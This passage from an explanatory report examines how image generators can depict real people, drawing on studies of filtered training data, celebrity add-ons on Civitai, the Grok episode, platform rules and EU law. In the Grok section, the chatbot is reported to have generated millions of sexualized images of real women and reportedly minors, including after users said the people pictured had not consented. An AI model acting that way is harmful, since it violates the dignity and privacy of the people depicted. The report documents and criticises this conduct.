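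Creţu and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using some models trained on data that included pictures of children and others trained without most of those pictures. They chose three child actors who became famous only after the training data was collected, and checked that the models could not generate their likenesses from their names. They then personalized the models with eight photographs of each child and generated harmless pictures of them wearing glasses.

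Five members of the research team rated how confident they were that each picture showed the right child. On a seven-point scale, the filtered models scored 0.16 points higher than the unfiltered ones with one training collection and 0.31 higher with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few raters and only 30 pictures per model, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The filtered data still contained adults' faces and some children the filter had missed. The result suggests that removing most pictures of children makes little difference to personalization. It does not show what would happen if the training data contained no faces.

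Another test used a subject that was certainly missing from the training data, a cartoon creature made public after Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model couldn't draw it from its name or from descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the creature as requested in 87 of 100 attempts. This is evidence that a model can learn a new subject after its original training, but the creature resembles a cat, and Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw cats and cartoons.

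The evidence on removing sexual images is also discouraging. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out of its training data pictures that a filter scored as very likely to be sexual, yet Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which the model still produced explicit images. In their own experiments, a modest amount of further training largely undid the effect of filtering out images of children. They conclude that such filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when anyone can download it.

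Users can also choose a different base model. Hawkins and colleagues report that two popular versions of Stable Diffusion together had five million downloads a month. Releasing a model without faces would not take those versions out of circulation.

### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined Civitai, a website where people share image generators and add-ons for them. By the end of 2024 it hosted 34,439 of these models tagged "Celebrity", 80% of which were also tagged as LoRA, a type of add-on. Users had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also examined 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, another hosting platform, and found about 2,080 meant to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women.

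The researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they judged the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". These figures probably understate the use of the models for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited such images of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid explicit labels.

The study doesn't report what share of models depict less-known people. The tags "Instagram" or "Insta" appeared on 3.4% of the "Celebrity" models, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. But the tags don't reliably identify less-known people, since models of film stars can have them too and models of little-known people may not. This kind of count would also miss most models of private individuals. Someone who makes an add-on of a former partner has little reason to call her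 a celebrity or to publish the file, and the closer examination left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads.

Schools provide better evidence that private people are affected. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person) of someone connected to their school. Many students may have heard of the same case, so this isn't the share of students who have been victims. But most of the people in these pictures are presumably classmates or teachers, like the Brazilian girls whose classmates took photographs from their social media profiles.

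A shared add-on may also expose the photographs used to make it. Ruiz and colleagues found that a personalized model sometimes produced pictures very similar to the supplied photographs, especially when the prompt described the same setting. If someone trained an add-on on private photographs of Nora and published it, other users might be able to generate near-copies of those photographs.

### The Grok episode

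In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could alter a photograph of a real person by typing a short request to the chatbot Grok, without training a model or collecting several pictures of that person. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that users made sexualized images of women, politicians, celebrities and reportedly minors from ordinary photographs posted online.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images of women, men and children in that time, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

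The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the original category was sexualized images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition. Both organizations counted what Grok produced, so their totals don't show how many images began with a photograph of a real person, or how many of those people had agreed.

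X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualized pictures of people even after users said the people pictured had not consented.

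Grok could alter these photographs whether or not it had trained on them. Regulators in Ireland and Britain are investigating whether the companies processed people's personal data lawfully. They don't first have to decide whether the model contains personal data, because an uploaded photograph of an identifiable person is already personal data.

### Checks on uploaded photographs

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can inspect both the uploaded photograph and the result. It could require users to prove that the face is their own, for example by taking a live picture with their camera for the company to compare with the upload. But the company would then have to collect face data from every user, and people could not use the generator to restore a portrait of their grandmother.

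A simpler rule is to refuse to make a sexual image from anyone's photograph. The company can apply it without knowing who the person is, though its software will miss some images and block some harmless ones. The rule wouldn't stop somebody from making a picture of Nora in handcuffs, which isn't sexual but harms her by suggesting something false.

The company also has to want the checks to work. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. No check on a company's servers affects people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

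### Rules for hosting models

Websites that host models can refuse those that depict real people without consent. In late 2024, Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 such models there. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. Both sites may have changed their rules since.

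Enforcement can work. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models there designed to make such images. A few people upload a large share of the models, and one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" ones, so banning the most active accounts could reduce the supply considerably. This would mainly help public figures, since someone who wants pictures of a private individual can make an add-on without publishing it.

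### Laws against non-consensual images

According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), an EU ban on AI-generated sexual or intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material starts on 2 December 2026. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban prohibits providers from putting an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards. It is unclear what would count as adequate for an open-weight model, because users can often remove the safeguards after downloading it.

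The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading "nudification" websites were still online on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The first day is too early to judge how well regulators will enforce the ban, but it does show that the sites' operators did not feel obliged to close in advance.

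Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. The pace of existing cases gives this some support. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its investigation into X in January and was only starting to decide in October whether the company had broken the law. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

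These laws are more useful to Nora than rules about training data, because she wouldn't have to show that any model had trained on her photograph. But she would need to know about the images, the law would have to apply to whoever made or hosted them, and the EU ban covers only sexual fakes.

### Altering photographs before posting them

Some software alters photographs in ways people barely notice, so that an image generator personalized with them should learn a distorted face. Researchers have generally found this protection fragile. Resizing, compression or software designed to clean the picture can remove much of it, and changes designed against one model may not work against another.

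The protection may also stop working later. Nora's sister can alter the snapshot only before she posts it, while anyone who saves it can wait for a better cleaning tool or a new generator. The unaltered pictures already online remain usable, and every relative who posts a new one would have to use the software. The software may discourage casual misuse, but Nora shouldn't rely on it.

Keeping photographs off public pages is more reliable, though a single picture can now be enough to make a likeness. Creţu and colleagues point out that someone can also get pictures without using the web, by photographing a person in public.

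### What cleaning the training data still achieves

Removing private people from the training data is still useful even if personalization is this easy. Somebody who personalizes a model already has photographs of the person, whereas a near-copy can give a real photograph to someone who has never had it. A model that had retained the doctor's photographs of Lapine could reveal what she looked like before and after surgery, which a fake hospital picture made by a stranger from an ordinary portrait wouldn't show.

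A base model that has learned someone's face also makes misuse easier, because users need only the person's name. This hardly matters for Nora, who has too few photographs for a model to learn her likeness. It matters more for a child whose parents posted hundreds of captioned photographs on a blog, especially if they later delete it. Strangers could then no longer take pictures from the blog, but a model trained earlier could still draw the child.

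A developer still can't justify copying Nora's snapshot by pointing out that a stranger could have misused it too. Publishing the dataset's table can even help the stranger, who can search the captions for her name and find pictures to supply.
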